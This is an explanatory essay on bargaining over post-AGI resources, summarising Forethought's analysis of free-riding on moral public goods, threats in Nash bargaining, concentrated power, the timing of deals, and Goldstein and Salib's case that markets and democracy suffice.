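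Everyone also has a reason to cheat. In the example with a million galaxies, someone who kept their galaxy for simulations while the others made consensium would get 1,000.999 units instead of 1,000. If enough people reasoned this way, the agreement would collapse. This is the *free-rider problem*, and moral public goods are especially prone to it because nobody can exclude those who didn't contribute from the benefits.

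One possible solution is a contract under which nobody pays unless enough people sign. If everyone must sign, one refusal is enough to block it, but if 90% is enough, each person can hope that the others will reach the target without them. Forethought calculates that such a contract would succeed about a third of the time among 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own. Among 100 million people who value it 0.001% as much, it would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit of about $900.

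Better technology might make cheating easier, since people could change their own values to stop caring about the shared good and so avoid being asked to pay for it. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely and letting governments tax people to fund shared goods that voters choose.

Another proposal, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, assumes that vast numbers of distant beings make decisions much as we do. If I choose the shared good, that is evidence that they will too. This removes the temptation to cheat, and it would apply even to a dictator. But it persuades only people who think they should act on such evidence even though they can't cause the distant choices.

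The case for moral public goods also depends on people's preferences. If people set aside fixed shares of their budgets for themselves and for others, as they roughly seem to today, making the shared good cheaper doesn't increase spending on it.

Spreading resources more widely can even reduce spending on the shared good. Suppose each person would spend their first unit of resources on themselves and anything beyond that on the shared good. A single owner would spend all but one unit on the shared good, whereas 10 billion owners would first spend 10 billion units on themselves, even if they coordinated.

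Coordination is also impossible if people share no values, and unnecessary if they share them all. If they share some, they may prefer a narrower coalition. A nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as consensium would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide, because a dollar from each compatriot spent on the nation is worth ten times as much to them as a dollar from everyone spent on consensium. The coalition's shared good might also be something that outsiders dislike, such as very harsh punishment for wrongdoers.

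### Threats

Someone can also extract concessions in a bargain by threatening to do harm. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources, and whether or not he gives in, he may end up worse off than if she had never existed.

Nash's rule rewards threats to lower the other side's fallback, because it divides the gains over the fallbacks. If Alice and Bob are both linear and their fallbacks are zero, they split the resources evenly. If Alice can credibly lower Bob's fallback to −0.5 without lowering her own, she gets 75% of the resources, and if she can lower it to −1, she gets all of them.

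Views that give heavy weight to bad outcomes are the most exposed to threats. Suppose Alice would devote a tenth of all resources to creating suffering if Bob refused a deal. If Bob weighs suffering and happiness equally, his fallback falls to −0.1, and Alice gets 55% of the resources. If he gives suffering ten times as much weight, his fallback is −1, and she gets everything. People who refuse to make threats cannot push back in a comparable way.

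Some threats may fail and be carried out. Forethought considers how various moral views would judge a future in which people trade freely, but a small yet meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats.

| Moral view | Would the future be mostly-great? | And if nobody carried out threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods first, doesn't weigh bads heavily | Probably | Probably |
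| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods first, weighs bads heavily | Probably not | Probably |
| Bounded, counts goods and bads separately | Probably not | Probably |
| Linear | Probably not, unless other people's aims happen to fit | Probably not, unless other people's aims happen to fit |

Preventing threats matters most to people whose bounded values would otherwise be easy to satisfy. Forethought is unsure whether different groups could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats. There is little public research on the problem, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

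Coordination may add to the danger. If a group can act together to fund what its members all value, someone can also threaten the whole group at once with something they all hate.

### Too few people at the table

A bargain serves only the views of people who have some power. A satiable party with a one-in-a-million chance of winning could trade that chance for almost everything it wants, but a party with no chance has nothing to trade. If one person in a million holds some view, and 1,000 people resembling the general public control the world, the chance that any of them holds it is about 0.1%. Concentrated power also removes most of the gains from moral public goods, because those gains depend on having many contributors.

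People without power would then have to rely on generosity. This could take very little, since a star for each of the eight billion people alive today would use less than a trillionth of the available stars. But a ruler who doesn't care about other people at all may not give up even that much.

Wide participation doesn't guarantee good bargains either. A majority could vote to ban something that it has little use for but a minority values highly. Suppose 51 people would each pay $1 for a ban, and 49 would each pay $100 to avoid it. The ban would pass, even though the minority could have paid each member of the majority $10 to drop it and still come out far ahead. Letting people buy exemptions would allow that payment, but it would also encourage people to propose bans just to collect money.

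### Bargaining before or after people are rich

People with both satiable and linear wants, as in the earlier quasilinear model, may accept very different terms depending on when they bargain. Suppose 90% of what someone wants is a comfortable life, for which k is one star, and the other 10% is satisfied in proportion to their share of all the stars. They are bargaining with a linear party, and neither gets any stars without an agreement.

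If the person's comfortable life depends on the agreement, the Nash bargain gives them about 10⁻¹¹ of the stars and the linear party nearly all the rest. If they will be comfortable whatever happens, they are bargaining only to satisfy their linear desire for stars, and the Nash bargain gives them half. Compared with the first case, their value rises only from 0.9 to 0.95, while the linear party's falls from almost 1 to 0.5.

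Linear parties therefore have a strong reason to bargain early, and other parties may have one too. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out, just as a house can be insured only before it burns down. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do most of what people can.)

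Its main example concerns two great powers such as the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources, and the one that gains a decisive technological lead will control 10,000, leaving the other with 1. Each has an even chance of winning. If their returns are logarithmic, each values the contest the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to share the prize would give each 5,000.

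The leader prefers the contest to an even split once its chance of winning passes about 92%. At 99%, the leader would accept nothing below about 9,100 units, while the other side would accept anything above about 1.1. If the winner is certain, there is no deal that both sides would prefer to the contest. The example depends on diminishing returns. Powers with linear returns would get 5,000.5 units on average from a contest at even odds, so they would have no reason to share unless the contest did damage.

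The same uncertainty allows cautious people to buy insurance from people with linear returns. Suppose two people will each have 1 unit of wealth if nobody ever sells the stars and 1,000 units if somebody does, with both outcomes equally likely. One is cautious, with logarithmic returns, and the other has linear returns. The linear person promises their 1 unit in the poor outcome in return for 200 units in the rich one. The cautious person then has either 2 or 800 units, which is as good to them as a certain 40, up from about 32 without the deal. The linear person's average wealth rises from 500.5 to 600.

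People could make such deals about ethics too. Someone who would be far more motivated to do good if moral facts turned out to exist could agree to receive money if they do and pay if they don't. The two sides would need an arbiter they both trusted, and Forethought suggests a future AI system could fill that role.

Distance is a further reason to agree early. Tomasik points out that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, is 110 million light years across. Representatives from its most distant galaxies would need 110 million years to reach a congress at the centre and send back a decision. He thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before the first probes leave. But he doubts that distant settlers would keep the same values for billions of years, so even a perfect division might not prevent later conflicts.

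### The danger of deciding too soon

People who bargain early may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Inflation was high and few people knew how shares worked, so most sold their vouchers almost at once for very little. A small group of insiders became extremely rich. Someone who trades a claim to a million galaxies for a secure income might similarly regret it, and might be unable to get the galaxies back.

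Forethought proposes several safeguards. People could be required to show that they understand a deal before signing it. The law could bar people from staking more than, say, 10% of their future resources. Deals could include a clause that lets a wiser judge cancel them later if the terms were clearly foolish when the parties signed. These rules would reduce regret but also block some good bargains.

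Enforcing a bargain may be harder. Two great powers have no higher authority to appeal to, so they would need to stay evenly matched as they grew or build an enforcer that neither controlled. Courts can enforce private deals, but many won't enforce a promise to hand over income from a source that doesn't exist yet, such as a future distribution of stars.

*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) summarised this argument on a forum, where some readers proposed different early deals. OscarD worried that two rival blocs in space would bring war, threats and a wasteful race for resources. He preferred a single AI system that both powers would influence, since one agent weighing two moral views could trade between them more easily than two agents could. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people to work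 out the terms later. This lowers the risk of a foolish deal, but the weaker side would have to trust people over whom it may by then have no power.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that people need special deals, arguing that markets and democracy already let them compromise. People can trade resources until those who value them most own them, so the initial distribution need not last. Leaders who need millions of votes can't afford to buy them one by one, so they have a reason to spend on public goods. Rights protect minorities, voters can reverse bad decisions, and losers accept defeat because they may win next time. Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason why people with contracts, elections and laws would choose permanent bargains enforced by AI.

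Their reply is strongest on mistakes, since an election can undo one that a permanent treaty would preserve. It is weaker where the parties have no common government, as with the United States and China, or where a decision can't be reversed, as when settlers have already left at nearly the speed of light. The argument that trade will correct a bad first distribution is also weak if the owners all have linear values and want incompatible things.

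Democracy may need a bargain made in advance. Goldstein and Salib note that if AI systems could vote, anyone with enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters and decide an election. One remedy they consider is to bar ordinary majorities from making some decisions, as the US Bill of Rights does. Such a rule would have to be in force before the new voters outnumbered everyone else, and later generations would find it hard to change.
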